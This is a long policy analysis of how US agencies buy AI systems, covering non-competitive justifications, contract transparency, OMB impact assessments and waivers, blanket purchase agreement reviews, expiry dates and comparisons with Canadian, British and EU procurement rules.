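A justification is most useful while the agency can still change its plans. In August 2026, early notice led ICE to drop a plan to give data analysis work to Thomson Reuters Special Services (TRSS) without competition, after other companies responded. TRSS still won the five-year, $125 million agreement a month later, as *TRSS Wins $125M ICE Data Analytics BPA* (Smith, 2026) reports. Nobody had the same chance to respond to DHS's Palantir agreement, because DHS published its reasons too late.

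British public bodies usually have to publish a notice before they award a contract without competition. They must also publish the main details of a contract within 30 days of signing it. For most contracts above £5 million, they must publish a copy, with secrets removed, within 90 days. These duties apply to large orders under framework agreements as well as to new contracts. Under these rules, ICE would have had to publish its Palantir order by the end of July 2026, and readers could have checked whether it covered AI.

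Governments sometimes miss publication deadlines. In 2021 the High Court in London ruled that the health secretary had acted unlawfully by publishing pandemic contracts after the 30-day deadline in Britain's previous rules. When ICE placed its Palantir order, DHS's justification was already overdue. Barring offices from ordering until the justification is public would give agencies a reason to publish on time.

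### Linking each AI use to its contract

If DHS had to list the contract and order numbers in each inventory entry, a reader could find out which orders paid for ELITE and how much they cost. This would also help GAO's auditors, who had to get this information from officials. One order can pay for several tools, and several orders can pay for one tool, so an entry would need room for more than one number. Agencies would also have to update the entry whenever they moved a tool to a new agreement.

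Britain's closest equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to explain how they use algorithms in decisions. It has fields for the supplier's name, company number and role, how the public body bought the tool, and what impact assessments it carried out. ELITE's entry lacks most of the information about the purchase.

But departments were slow to fill in the template. In early 2024 the British government announced that all departments would have to use it. A year later, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, they and other public bodies had published only 33 records. The requirement is government policy, not law. American inventories have been more complete because Congress required them by statute, but only for five years from the end of 2022. Unless lawmakers extend the requirement, only OMB's instructions will oblige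 agencies to publish inventories after early 2028.

### Reports to Congress

Members of Congress can already ask for information that the public can't get. Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis asked GAO to review AI purchases. The review took 18 months and covered 13 purchases. A regular report would be less thorough but would let committees compare the same figures from year to year.

Several bills would move towards this kind of reporting. The SAMOSA Act, which the House passed in 2024 and members reintroduced in 2025, would make agencies assess all their software, including what they pay for and how much they use it, and send the results to Congress, OMB and GAO. Usage figures would have exposed RAVEn. But the bill is about waste in software licences, so agencies could comply without saying which products contain AI or affect people's rights.

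In 2024, Peters and Tillis introduced a bill specifically on AI purchasing. It would have required agencies to classify the risk of an AI system before buying it, and to include terms in contracts on reporting harmful incidents. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. A report that combined the two approaches by listing the spending, use and risk for each system would be much more useful to a committee than either bill alone. But it would add nothing to the existing records if agencies filled it with sentences like ICE's description.

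### Cost, security and trade secrets

Contracting officers already fill in dozens of boxes for each award, so one more would add little work, though filling it in correctly is harder. When many DHS offices completed a long inventory form with little checking, the results were uneven, and more boxes could produce more errors. A contract number is one of the easier additions because officials can copy it from the order. Describing what the AI does takes more work because someone has to understand the system.

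Security is a good reason to withhold some details, such as which intelligence sources a system uses. Records that are harmless individually can also reveal a plan when combined, a risk GSA recognizes in its AI clause. Security is a weaker reason to withhold an AI label for the ICE order. ICE published the functions of ImmigrationOS in 2025, and the new order's vendor and price are already public, so the label would reveal little more. If even a label would be sensitive, an agency could give it to congressional committees in a classified report.

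Vendors have a legitimate interest in keeping unit prices and technical designs from competitors, but agencies can redact these without withholding the whole document. For example, the State Department (2025) redacted the justification it published for its Palantir agreement, and readers could still see that the count of responses seemed inconsistent.

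## Reviews tied to each order

Published contract records help outsiders find an AI purchase after an agency has made it. An official can stop or change a purchase only if they have the power to refuse it and an occasion to use that power. In a new procurement, that occasion is the award. Under an existing agreement, an agency can review a purchase at four other points.

| Moment | Who decides | Evidence | If the answer is no |
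|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | The contracting officer, with the office that wants the software | Scope, price and funding; evidence about the AI only if the agency asks for it | The agency does not place the order and usually owes nothing |
| Before deployment | One official accepts the AI's risks and another authorizes its security | Tests, an impact assessment and an independent reviewer's comments | The system stays off, though the agency may already have paid |
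| When the model or its use changes | Usually the office that runs the system | Monitoring, notices from the vendor and repeated tests | The agency fixes the problem or stops using the AI |
| Once a year | Usually the contracting officer responsible for the BPA | Value, quantities, discounts and ordering procedures | The agency renegotiates, stops ordering or replaces the agreement |

### The annual review of a BPA

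Of the four, only the annual review comes from the rules on BPAs themselves. The FAR section *Blanket purchase agreements (BPAs)* (2026) requires the contracting officer to review each Schedule BPA at least once a year. The officer must decide in writing whether the Schedule contract is still in effect, whether the BPA is still the best value, and whether orders have exceeded the estimate and the agency could get a lower price.

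The overhaul kept this duty but loosened it. GSA requires the review "on an annual basis or prior to exercise of an option", whereas the codified rule mentioned options only as an example of when to do a yearly review. If a BPA's first option falls after three years, an agency could now argue that one review before that date is enough. GSA also doesn't specify which official must do the review. The Department of Transportation gave its own buyers the same wording in a class deviation of September 2025.

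Agencies can also set up simpler BPAs outside the Schedule, and the codified FAR required more for these. Under its *Review procedures* (2025), an official had to check a random sample of BPA files each year, and the contracting officer had to keep up with market changes that might justify using a different supplier. Agencies buying AI especially need to follow the market, because a better or cheaper model may appear within months.

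The rewritten *Part 13—Simplified Acquisition Procedures* (2025) has no section on these reviews. It refers buyers to another part of the FAR for the procedures and limits each purchase under such a BPA to the simplified acquisition threshold, now $350,000. An agency's own rules may still require the review. In the special operations purchasing supplement, *Review Procedures* makes the chief of the contracting office responsible for an annual review of every BPA and requires a record of how the office corrected any problems, but it relies on the FAR section that the rewrite left out.

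The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement estimates that about 52% of Schedule purchases go through BPAs. Total Schedule purchases exceed $70 billion a year, so by that estimate the Schedule review covers more than $36 billion. But GAO found in 2009 that agencies rarely carried out the reviews.

Even a careful review might reveal little about an AI system. GSA's five questions don't cover whether the software works, whom it affects or whether the vendor has changed the model. An official could consider all of this under "best value", but doesn't have to. When DHS's agreement with Palantir reaches its first anniversary on 12 February 2027, the reviewer can easily compare orders with the estimate, but judging value will be harder without a rival's price.

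Neither version of the rule specifies what happens if the BPA is no longer the best value. The agency can stop ordering, but orders already under way continue unless the agency ends them.

### What OMB requires before deployment

The most demanding review takes place before an agency starts using a system. Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires the agency to test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use and to plan how to reduce the risks.

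The agency must also complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its costs, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. The assessment also sets a schedule for reassessment. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and then an official signs to accept the risk.

The official must see the reviewer's comments but can sign anyway. OMB encourages agencies to give this responsibility to whoever is accountable for the results of the work. At the Benefits Office, that might be the head of claims processing. She would know best how a badly ranked claim could harm a disabled person, but she would also be under the most pressure to clear the backlog.

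After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and provide human oversight. When appropriate, people affected by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and appeal. If the agency can't meet the requirements, it must stop using the AI. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not sue merely because the Benefits Office had skipped the tests.

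### Three ways around the safeguards

An agency can avoid some or all of these requirements by deciding that a system is not high-impact. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding requests for critical benefits, detecting benefit fraud and tracking people's locations for law enforcement. An official who disagrees must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the decision. The agency must also publish a summary of its reasons. When Customs and Border Protection lowered the rating of its identity tool for travellers, it gave no reason in the inventory.

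OMB's test is whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, so human oversight alone does not make a system low-impact. DHS's argument that ICE officers check ELITE's addresses is therefore weaker than its argument that the officers base decisions on the whole investigation.

The same reasoning applies to the Benefits Office. A person might read every claim and make every payment decision, while the software's ranking largely determines who waits six months. If that delay significantly affects claimants' access to money, the ranking is a principal basis for the effect.

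Pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, their scale and duration are limited, and people can opt out where possible. The Benefits Office's one-branch trial could qualify, but the exemption should end when the office extends the software to the other 39 branches. OMB sets no maximum number of people or months for a pilot. ICE reclassified its licence plate reader as a pilot after about ten months in operation.

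An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after a written risk assessment of the particular system. The officer must find that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this power, must tell OMB within 30 days, and must renew the waiver every year. The agency must publish a summary.

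The "unacceptable impediment" ground becomes easier to use as an agency grows more dependent on a product. If staff have relied on a chatbot for a year, turning it off for failing a test could disrupt important services. Delaying the review may therefore make a waiver easier to justify.

### Whether the type of contract matters

OMB's safeguards apply to AI that an agency develops, uses or acquires, regardless of how it buys the system, so an order under a 2022 BPA gets the same treatment as a new contract. The main exceptions are for national security systems and intelligence agencies. OMB excludes AI used as a component of a national security system, and the Maven Smart System almost certainly falls under that exclusion. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact requirements.

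The contract affects what an agency can learn about a system. OMB expects that some agencies will not have access to the model or its code. These agencies can query the service and examine its answers, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. Querying requires little more than a user account, so officials can often do it even if their contract has no testing clause. Giving the vendor the data may show it what the agency is looking for, which conflicts with OMB's advice in M-25-22 to keep test data secret.

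The bigger problem is that agencies must meet the requirements in M-25-21 before they deploy AI, not before they order it. The memorandum only makes recommendations about buying AI. The Benefits Office could spend $400,000 on its software and then find that it ranks claims with handwritten medical notes last. The official deciding whether to accept that risk would know that refusing would waste much of the money.

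The office could avoid this by starting small, as Maven officials did, and placing the main order only after an official signs the assessment.

OMB notes that accepting the risks of an AI use does not replace the security authorization that any federal information system needs. For that authorization, a security official judges whether the system protects the agency's data and operations well enough, so a system that ranks disability claims badly could still pass.

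Agencies can reuse security evidence more easily than evidence about the AI's effects. Two departments that use the same cloud chatbot share most of its security arrangements, but one might use it to tidy emails and the other to summarize asylum interviews. OMB tells agencies to share assessments of AI performance and to simplify approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. This would help the Benefits Office's later branches if their claims resemble those in the trial.

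### When the model or its use changes

An order that stays within an agreement's scope can still change how an AI system affects people. OMB's safeguards help because they depend on how the system is used. An agency must monitor high-impact AI for changes to the system, its data or the conditions in which people use it. Its impact assessment must also include plans for reassessment after a "significant modification".

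A modification to the software or its purpose is significant if it changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier tests, training or documents misleading. When an update lets the Benefits Office's software draft letters to claimants, the earlier tests don't cover the letters, because they measured only how well the software ranked claims. The office should test the letters before staff use them.

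OMB does not specify who decides whether a change is significant. Staff who run the system will usually notice it first, but they may see a new feature as an improvement and not report it. A vendor's notice under GSA's AI clause could help, but it covers only changes that make a language model noticeably worse.

An agency could deal with this by agreeing in advance on events that always require another review, such as a replacement model, a new group of affected people, a new kind of decision or an extension of the order. Under such a rule, when FEMA extended its damage assessment model for a year, someone would have had to explain why the model was still good enough or limit how staff used it.

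### Canada's separate checks

Canada checks AI suppliers and AI uses separately. In 2019 its federal purchasing department created a list of pre-qualified AI suppliers in three bands, for contracts worth up to C$1 million, C$4 million and C$9 million. Companies had to provide evidence of their AI work and ethical practices. Like a US framework agreement, the list lets departments do some checks before they have a particular system in mind.

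A place on the list doesn't exempt a company's system from later review. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, also from 2019, covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. It applies whether a department buys or builds the system. Before using it, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment of about a hundred questions and publish the results.

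The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and the requirements increase with the level. Systems at level II and above need expert peer review. The head of the department must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system. The department must update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. It must also keep the right to access and test proprietary software for purposes such as audits and court cases.

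The Canadian rule differs from the American rules mainly in requiring agencies to publish their impact assessments. OMB requires agencies to complete assessments, but it only requires them to publish their inventories and summaries of certain decisions and waivers. Canada's immigration department has published its assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications, a task similar to the Benefits Office's ranking of claims. Under the Canadian rule, a disabled claimant could read about the software before it ranked her claim.

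The Canadian process also has weaknesses. Departments answer the questionnaire themselves, and an official who understates a system's effects may lower its level and avoid some of the checks. The directive is government policy, not a statute. It also does not cover AI purchases that involve no administrative decision, such as a chatbot that only helps staff write emails.

### AI that bypasses the purchasing review

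Reviews tied to orders can't catch AI that an agency gets without placing an order. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva, Leon and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities and found that AI can reach city offices through free tools, new features in software the city already has, and small purchases that need no competitive process. The staff who normally review purchases may never see these systems.

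The interviews can't show how often this happens, but there is similar evidence at state level. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) reports that governments get AI through renewals of broader technology contracts as well as separate purchases. Its analysis of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah found that 77% of provisions were boilerplate. Only 5.3% addressed transparency, and 2.4% fairness and accountability.

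The federation, a science policy organization, recommends standard AI clauses, reviews that become stricter with risk, and fact sheets from vendors. It wants fact sheets for renewals as well as new awards, which could help buyers find out what a vendor had added since the last contract. It also warns that cooperative purchasing, in which other governments adopt a contract one state has negotiated, can tie many of them to the same weak terms.

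Federal agencies have the same gaps. GSA got its maintenance chatbot with other software, and a $1 chatbot order is too small to trigger the rules on comparing vendors. OMB's definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. Its definition of high-impact AI has no such exception, so an office that used a word processor's assistant to rank claims should still need the safeguards. But the chief AI officer can enforce those safeguards only if someone reports the use.

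### Building reviews into new BPAs

HHS could write these reviews into its planned BPA for advanced AI models from the start. Commerce may have a similar opportunity. Federal News Network's *Commerce’s cloud BPA signals template for AI, post-quantum buys* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer, Brian Epley, said BPAs for AI could follow its consolidation of cloud purchases.

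GSA's procedures don't require an AI review in either agreement, but they let agencies include one. Every Schedule BPA must include ordering procedures that identify who may order and "any limitations surrounding the placement of orders". HHS could use that provision to prohibit orders for a high-impact use until an official has signed the impact assessment. The annual review must check whether buyers are following the ordering procedures, so it would then also have to check whether they completed the AI reviews.

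An order form could require the agency to state what decisions the AI will influence, whether the use is high-impact, and when the agency last tested the model for that use. The contracting officer would only need to refuse an order if the assessment was missing or covered a different use, and the chief AI officer's staff could judge the assessment's quality.

If HHS includes several companies in the BPA, an office could run the same past cases through each model before ordering. The test would help it choose a vendor and decide whether to use AI at all. HHS would need to include these requirements in its request for quotes so that vendors can price the work. Adding them later would require the vendors' consent and perhaps more money.

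Commerce has an advantage because it includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has expertise in testing AI. But its contracting officers must also follow the shorter, rewritten FAR text from 15 January 2026 (Department of Commerce, 2025). That text would not prompt drafters to include AI reviews, so they would have to choose to add them.

### Delay, staffing and paperwork

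Delay is a serious objection to reviewing each order because AI changes quickly. Anil Chaudhry, a senior adviser at the Department of Transportation, said that model capabilities were doubling roughly every seven months (Bennet, 2026, *GSA, NASA, DOT Officials Share New AI Procurement Strategies*). At that rate, they would double more than three times during a two-year procurement. Adding months of review to each order would remove much of the benefit of framework agreements.

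But rapid change also makes old evidence less reliable. A model's capabilities could nearly double twice between annual reviews, so annual reviews alone would be too infrequent. Reviewing a system when its model changes would be more useful than repeating a full assessment for every order. An office that is only buying more licences for a use its agency has already tested could confirm that nothing important has changed and place the order the same day.

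The shortage of technical staff is harder to solve, because the systems to review are multiplying. According to GAO, agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. If every order needed a full assessment, the few people able to test a benefits system would spend much of their time testing email assistants. Agencies could save time by giving common office uses a standing approval and sharing test results with each other, but someone would still have to test high-impact systems in the setting where staff will use them.

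Without those experts, reviews can easily become paperwork. An office might copy the vendor's accuracy figure into the assessment, ask a colleague to act as the independent reviewer, and get a signature the same afternoon. Every document would be complete, but nobody would have tested the system on the agency's own cases. Officials can also deploy a system before they finish the safeguards, as ICE's "in-progress" entries for its licence plate reader show.

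To show how often reviews change anything, agencies could report how many AI uses they tested, how many they changed or stopped, and why. These figures would need careful interpretation, because offices may drop weak proposals before review, and an agency that buys sensibly may have little to reject. But if an agency approved hundreds of uses without changing one, an inspector general would have a good reason to examine a sample.

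Reviews can lead an agency to give up even a system with an important purpose, as Veterans Affairs did with its tool for detecting signs of suicidal thinking. That decision required evidence about the tool's performance, something to compare it with, and an official willing to stop using it.

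## Expiry dates and spending limits

A review happens only if somebody holds it, and changes something only if that person is willing to refuse. An expiry date stops the agency from placing more orders unless someone acts.

An agreement can end or reopen at a date, at a spending limit, or when the product or its use changes materially. If it ends, the agency needs a new agreement before it can order again. If it reopens, it continues, but other vendors can join or compete. The Benefits Office's department has a contract that ends after five years or $50 million of orders, whichever comes first, but nothing in it would stop orders if software that ranks claims started flagging fraud.

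### How long US agreements may last

The codified FAR limits BPAs in Subpart 8.4 and options, which let an agency extend a contract on terms already agreed, in Subpart 17.2. The overhaul removed most of these limits.

| Arrangement | Codified rule | After the overhaul |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule contract | Up to 20 years, including options | The same |
| Multiple-award Schedule BPA | Generally five years, or longer if the programme needs it | Whatever ordering period the agency sets |
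| Single-award Schedule BPA | One year, plus up to four one-year options | Whatever ordering period the agency sets |
| Contract with options | Five years in total unless the agency approves more; IT contracts exempt | No general limit |
| Multi-year contract, which commits the government for several years without options | Five years | Five years |

Smith and Burkhart (2025), in *FAR Overhaul Series*, explain that a contracting officer may now use options to extend a contract past five years unless the agency's own rules forbid it. The old limit on options never covered information technology, so for AI the more important change is the removal of the limit on BPAs, which did cover AI software. An agency could now sign a ten-year BPA with one vendor and no options, and the annual review would be the only scheduled occasion to reconsider it.

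Agencies are already using this freedom to seek BPAs with ten-year ordering periods, according to the Coalition for Government Procurement's *The RFO Highlights the Need for Evergreen Contracting* (2026). A BPA still can't outlast the vendor's Schedule contract, including its options, so a vendor with eight years left on its contract can't hold a ten-year BPA unless it wins a new Schedule contract. The coalition counts $23.4 billion of BPA spending in 2025, or 46% of Schedule sales. That total is well below the $36 billion or more that the broader trade estimate implies for the annual reviews.

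The Department of Defense has a separate limit for its own IDIQ contracts. *Subpart 217.2* of its purchasing rules normally allows ten years of ordering, the length of the Army's agreement with Palantir. Work can continue past that limit, and an order needs approval from the department's senior procurement executive only if it would run more than a year beyond it.

Options to extend a contract are supposed to make an agency reconsider it each year. Under the codified rules, the contracting officer must find that extending is the most advantageous choice, either by inviting new offers or by looking informally at the market. The officer can also conclude that too little time has passed for the market to have changed, which is hard to defend for AI. The rules also forbid options where market prices are likely to change substantially. A strict reading would rule out options for much of the AI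 that agencies buy, yet AI orders at DHS and the State Department include them.

She should also weigh the need for continuity and the cost of disruption. These are sensible considerations, but the more an agency depends on the vendor, the easier they make it to justify renewal.

Most large AI agreements last about five years, including DHS's agreements with Palantir and Carahsoft and the Army's Maven contract. The State Department's medical bureau has five and a half years to order from Palantir, and the extra six months probably come from a standard clause for extending services. The OneGov discounts are much shorter. ChatGPT's lasts 27 months. In *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, Konkel (2026) reports discounts until 30 September 2028 from a Maryland firm whose name is easily confused with that of GSA's USAi platform.

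The administration favors expiry dates for its own rules. According to Schwabe, sections of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) that no statute requires would expire after four years unless the government renewed them.

### The European limits on time and value

EU law limits a framework agreement to four years unless the buyer can justify a longer one. *Antitrust and Coopservice*, a commentary on an earlier EU case, points out that no other type of public contract has a time limit, and takes this as a sign that lawmakers feared abuse. The fear is reasonable because a supplier that misses the original competition can't join an EU framework later, and neither can a public body that the original notice did not identify. But orders can outlast the framework, so a buyer can place a long one in the final month.

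The limit on value comes from a Danish dispute over equipment for tube-feeding patients. In 2019 Region Nordjylland, a regional health authority, invited tenders for a framework agreement without stating how much it or a second region might buy. Simonsen & Weel, which lost the tender, complained to Denmark's procurement appeals board. According to Philip Lee's *Public procurement case law update*, the regions argued that stating a maximum was optional, and that an earlier ruling requiring one applied only to buyers acting on behalf of others. The board referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

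The court rejected that argument in June 2021. A buyer must state the maximum quantity or value, and according to Plesner's *CJEU* (2021), the agreement has no further effect once orders reach that maximum. VBK's *Clarification on the dos and don'ts of framework agreements* explains that the buyer can put the figure in the tender documents instead of the contract notice, and can still make changes that are not substantial. However, the court held that omitting the figure does not trigger automatic cancellation if the buyer had published a contract notice.

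US IDIQ contracts also have ceilings, but the Army was able to raise Maven's from $480 million to $1.275 billion with one modification. Under the EU's ordinary rules, which don't govern most defence purchases, a change worth more than 50% of the original contract generally requires a new tender. Under that limit, a single change could have raised Maven's ceiling to no more than $720 million. The limit applies to each change separately, so three increases could have reached $1.2 billion, but EU law forbids buyers from splitting changes to evade it.

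A Schedule BPA has less protection still. Under GSA's procedures, an agency can go on ordering after it has passed the estimate.

### Open frameworks in Britain

Britain's Procurement Act 2023 keeps the four-year limit for most frameworks and allows eight years for defence and utilities. A public body may set a longer term if the nature of the purchase requires it, but must explain why in its notice.

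The act also created the open framework, which can last eight years in any sector because the public body has to let new suppliers join. Legally it is a series of frameworks on substantially the same terms, each of which ends when the next begins. It must reopen within the first three years and at least every five years after that. Existing suppliers can rely on their old tenders to stay in. If only one supplier holds the agreement, the limit is four years.

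The rule allows a long gap late in the agreement. A public body that signed in January 2027 and reopened in January 2030 could admit no new suppliers until the agreement ended in January 2035. That five-year gap is longer than an ordinary framework may last, and an AI company founded in 2031 would have to wait four years for a place.

### The proposed EU reform

In September 2026, the European Commission proposed a single regulation to replace its three procurement directives, after a draft leaked in July. According to Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026), under the reform a framework with one supplier could last three years instead of four, and one with several suppliers could last five. The distinction makes sense because several suppliers can still compete for orders while a framework is closed to new suppliers.

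The draft was less strict on value. It dropped the 50% limit on changes and only required buyers to publish a notice before making a change above that figure. The adopted proposal keeps the notice and treats changes of up to 15% as insubstantial, according to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*. The firm's summary does not mention framework lengths, so the adopted proposal may not include the three-year and five-year terms.

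The new rules would apply two years after they enter into force, and Clifford Chance expects them to apply from 2029 at the earliest. Seventeen member states would have preferred a directive to a regulation.

### Whether limits bring in new vendors

No published study appears to measure whether expiry dates bring new vendors into framework agreements, for AI or anything else. The indirect evidence is mixed. Agencies started asking for ten-year BPAs soon after the five-year limit ended, which suggests that the limit had constrained them. When GSA replaced its Alliant technology contract, 20 of the first 43 winners were not among the vendors that had received most of the spending under the old one.

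Agencies can also postpone an expiry date. NIH's old technology contracts were due to expire in 2022, but NIH kept extending them while protests delayed their replacement, CIO-SP4.

*Spotting 'concrete boats'* (Miller, 2026), a commentary for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, traces the five-year habit to a 1969 military purchasing rule. Miller writes that agencies almost always exercise their options because a new competition is so much work. This is his judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the incentives. His other example, Kodak, outsourced its computing to IBM for ten years and later went bankrupt, but this proves little about contract length because digital photography was destroying Kodak's main business.

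Europe's experience suggests a time limit alone is not enough to protect competition. Loyens & Loeff report that the EU's Court of Auditors has criticized falling competition and more frequent single-bid tenders, which occurred while the four-year rule was in force. The criticism covers all public contracts, and competition might have fallen further without the limit. In Britain, the first compulsory reopenings are not due until early 2028.

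### A $100 million agreement with three triggers

Suppose the Benefits Office's department signs a five-year, $100 million agreement with one vendor for software that processes claims. It writes three triggers into the ordering procedures:

- Other vendors may compete for the remaining work every two years.
- They may also compete once orders reach $50 million.
- If the software gains a function that changes how it affects claimants, nobody may use that function until the department has tested it and decided whether it needs its own competition.

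Work already ordered continues in every case. The table shows when each trigger would take effect for three patterns of use.

| What happens | Two-year reopening | $50 million trigger | Change of function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady orders of $20 million a year | Month 24, with $40 million ordered | Month 30 | Not triggered |
| Rapid growth, at $4 million a month | Month 24, with $96 million ordered | Month 13 | Not triggered |
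| Orders of $200,000 a month; in month 9 the software starts recommending refusals | Month 24, after 15 months of refusals | Never | Month 9, with $1.8 million ordered |

If spending grows rapidly, the two-year expiry date comes too late to matter, because rivals could compete for only the last $4 million. The spending limit would leave about $50 million open to competition. The software that recommends refusals would cost only $12 million over five years, so it would never trigger a spending limit, even though it may do claimants the most harm. If the only change is that a rival releases a much better product, only the expiry date guarantees that the department will review the contract.

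The department should set the spending trigger at $50 million rather than 50% of the ceiling, because a percentage trigger changes whenever the ceiling does. By September 2025, the Army had obligated more than $240 million, half of Maven's original ceiling, but it had raised the ceiling in May, which moved the halfway point to $637.5 million. The department should also count options and any orders for the same software under other agreements. Otherwise, a vendor's sales could pass $50 million without anyone having to act.

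If each reopened competition cost $300,000 in staff time, the steady agreement would have $60 million left to order at month 24, so a price cut of 0.5% would cover the cost. The small agreement would have $7.2 million left and would need a cut of more than 4%. A small agreement might therefore drop the two-year competition but keep the change-of-function trigger, which usually requires only a test.

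Reopening also takes time. At $4 million a month, even a six-week competition, like the Army's for its ammunition software, would delay $6 million of orders. The department could avoid this by starting the competition when orders reached $44 million.

The State Department medical bureau's agreement with Palantir is a real example of almost the same size. Under that agreement, the two-year and spending triggers would both have taken effect within about three years.

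### When the date arrives without an exit plan

An expiry date forces a decision, but it doesn't ensure that the agency has an alternative. Suppose that six months before the five years are up, the Benefits Office's department asks what it would take to change vendor. Staff don't know whether they can export their prompts and corrections in a form another product can read. No other product has security authorization. A competition would take longer than six months, and the office can't stop handling claims in the meantime. The contracting officer writes that only the present vendor can provide the service without a break, which by then is true. She signs a one-year extension without competition, and staff spend another year building on the same product.

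Miller describes how DHS gave General Dynamics $36 million without competition to continue work on a biometric identification system, a project the company had been on for more than ten years. DHS justified the award by citing the company's knowledge of "often-undocumented business logic" and an automation tool the company had built. Miller infers that DHS did not understand its own system well enough for anyone else to run it.

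The new contract was to help DHS shut down one old system and start using its replacement by September 2026, so this extension at least had a planned end. But DHS agreed to pay for hours worked instead of a fixed price for the result, which gave the company little reason to hurry. HHS was in a similar position with Claude after only about a year of use.

A department can work out when to start replacing a product by counting back from the end of its agreement. If it needs six months to run the old and new products side by side, and a new contract takes the two years that Veterans Affairs officials described, it must start 30 months before the end, which is halfway through a five-year agreement. If several vendors already hold places on the framework and can compete in six weeks, it can start less than eight months before the end. A two-year limit would not work with a two-year procurement,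 because the department would have to start before the agreement began.

### What to prepare beforehand

The department already owns the claims, so the data it could lose are mostly what staff create while using the software: prompts, corrections to rankings, rules about who may see which file, and the past cases they use for testing. The agreement should set the export format, deadline and price while the vendor still wants the sale. Someone other than the vendor should then load a sample export into another product, because an untested export may turn out to be files with no explanation.

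The DHS contractor's advantage came partly from rules that nobody had written down, so a data export wouldn't have captured them. The department could require the vendor to document each rule when adding it, and have one of its own staff check the document against how the software behaves.

A second vendor needs a small, live order and its own security authorization. An order worth $400,000 a year would add 2% to the cost of the steady agreement. One branch could process real claims with the second product, which would show whether staff can manage with it and give the department a second price to compare.

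The department needs money and staff for the competition before the agreement expires. It could set aside the $300,000 when it signs the agreement and name the official who must start the work in month 30. It could also agree in advance on a price for one short extension of perhaps six months, which it could use only after inviting offers. The vendor would then gain little from delay, and the department would have some protection if a protest held up the new award.

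Once a year, one branch could turn off the main product for a day and process claims with the substitute. The first attempt would probably go badly, but it would be much better to discover the problems in year two than in year five.

### The case for long terms

Miller argues for three-year contracts, but he accepts that some work takes five years or more and that vendors may need a long time to recover a large investment. This can be true of AI for classified networks, because a vendor may have to obtain clearances and connect its product to many systems before it earns much.

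A long ordering period gives the vendor less security than it seems to, because the agency can usually stop ordering or decline an option. If the purpose is to encourage the vendor to invest, a larger guaranteed minimum or a multi-year contract would do that more directly. A five-year blanket purchase agreement with no minimum keeps rivals out without committing the agency to buy anything.

Price is a weaker reason to sign a long contract for AI than for most purchases. A long fixed price protects a buyer when prices rise, but an agency that fixed the price of a language model in 2027 could be overpaying for an outdated one by 2029. With a discount from list price, the agency pays less if the vendor cuts its prices, but not if a rival does. The department would do better to ask for a long price ceiling and keep the right to leave the contract.

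Continuity is the strongest reason not to reopen an agreement. Staff need time to learn a system, every change of vendor risks mistakes in live cases, and equipment in different offices has to work together. Wilkinson reports that DHS wanted to avoid inconsistencies when it centralized the purchase of biometric capture devices through IDIQ contracts with ceilings of more than $440 million. But reopening an agreement does not always mean changing vendors. If the incumbent wins the new competition, there is no disruption, and the agency learns that it was getting a good deal.

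Frequent competitions also cost bidders money. The European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules* estimates that the proposed reform would save €650 million a year in administration, €570 million of it for companies. If that is roughly right, bidders bear much of the administrative cost, which small AI firms are least able to afford.

The Coalition for Government Procurement wants to go further and let Schedule contracts run indefinitely, with a new option every five years. Without this change, it expects that new offers for Schedule contracts could more than double as vendors reapply early to qualify for ten-year BPAs. The proposal is reasonable for Schedule contracts because the Schedule stays open to new vendors, so one company's indefinite contract doesn't exclude others. But a ten-year BPA with a single vendor does, and the coalition's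 argument about paperwork doesn't justify making such BPAs longer.
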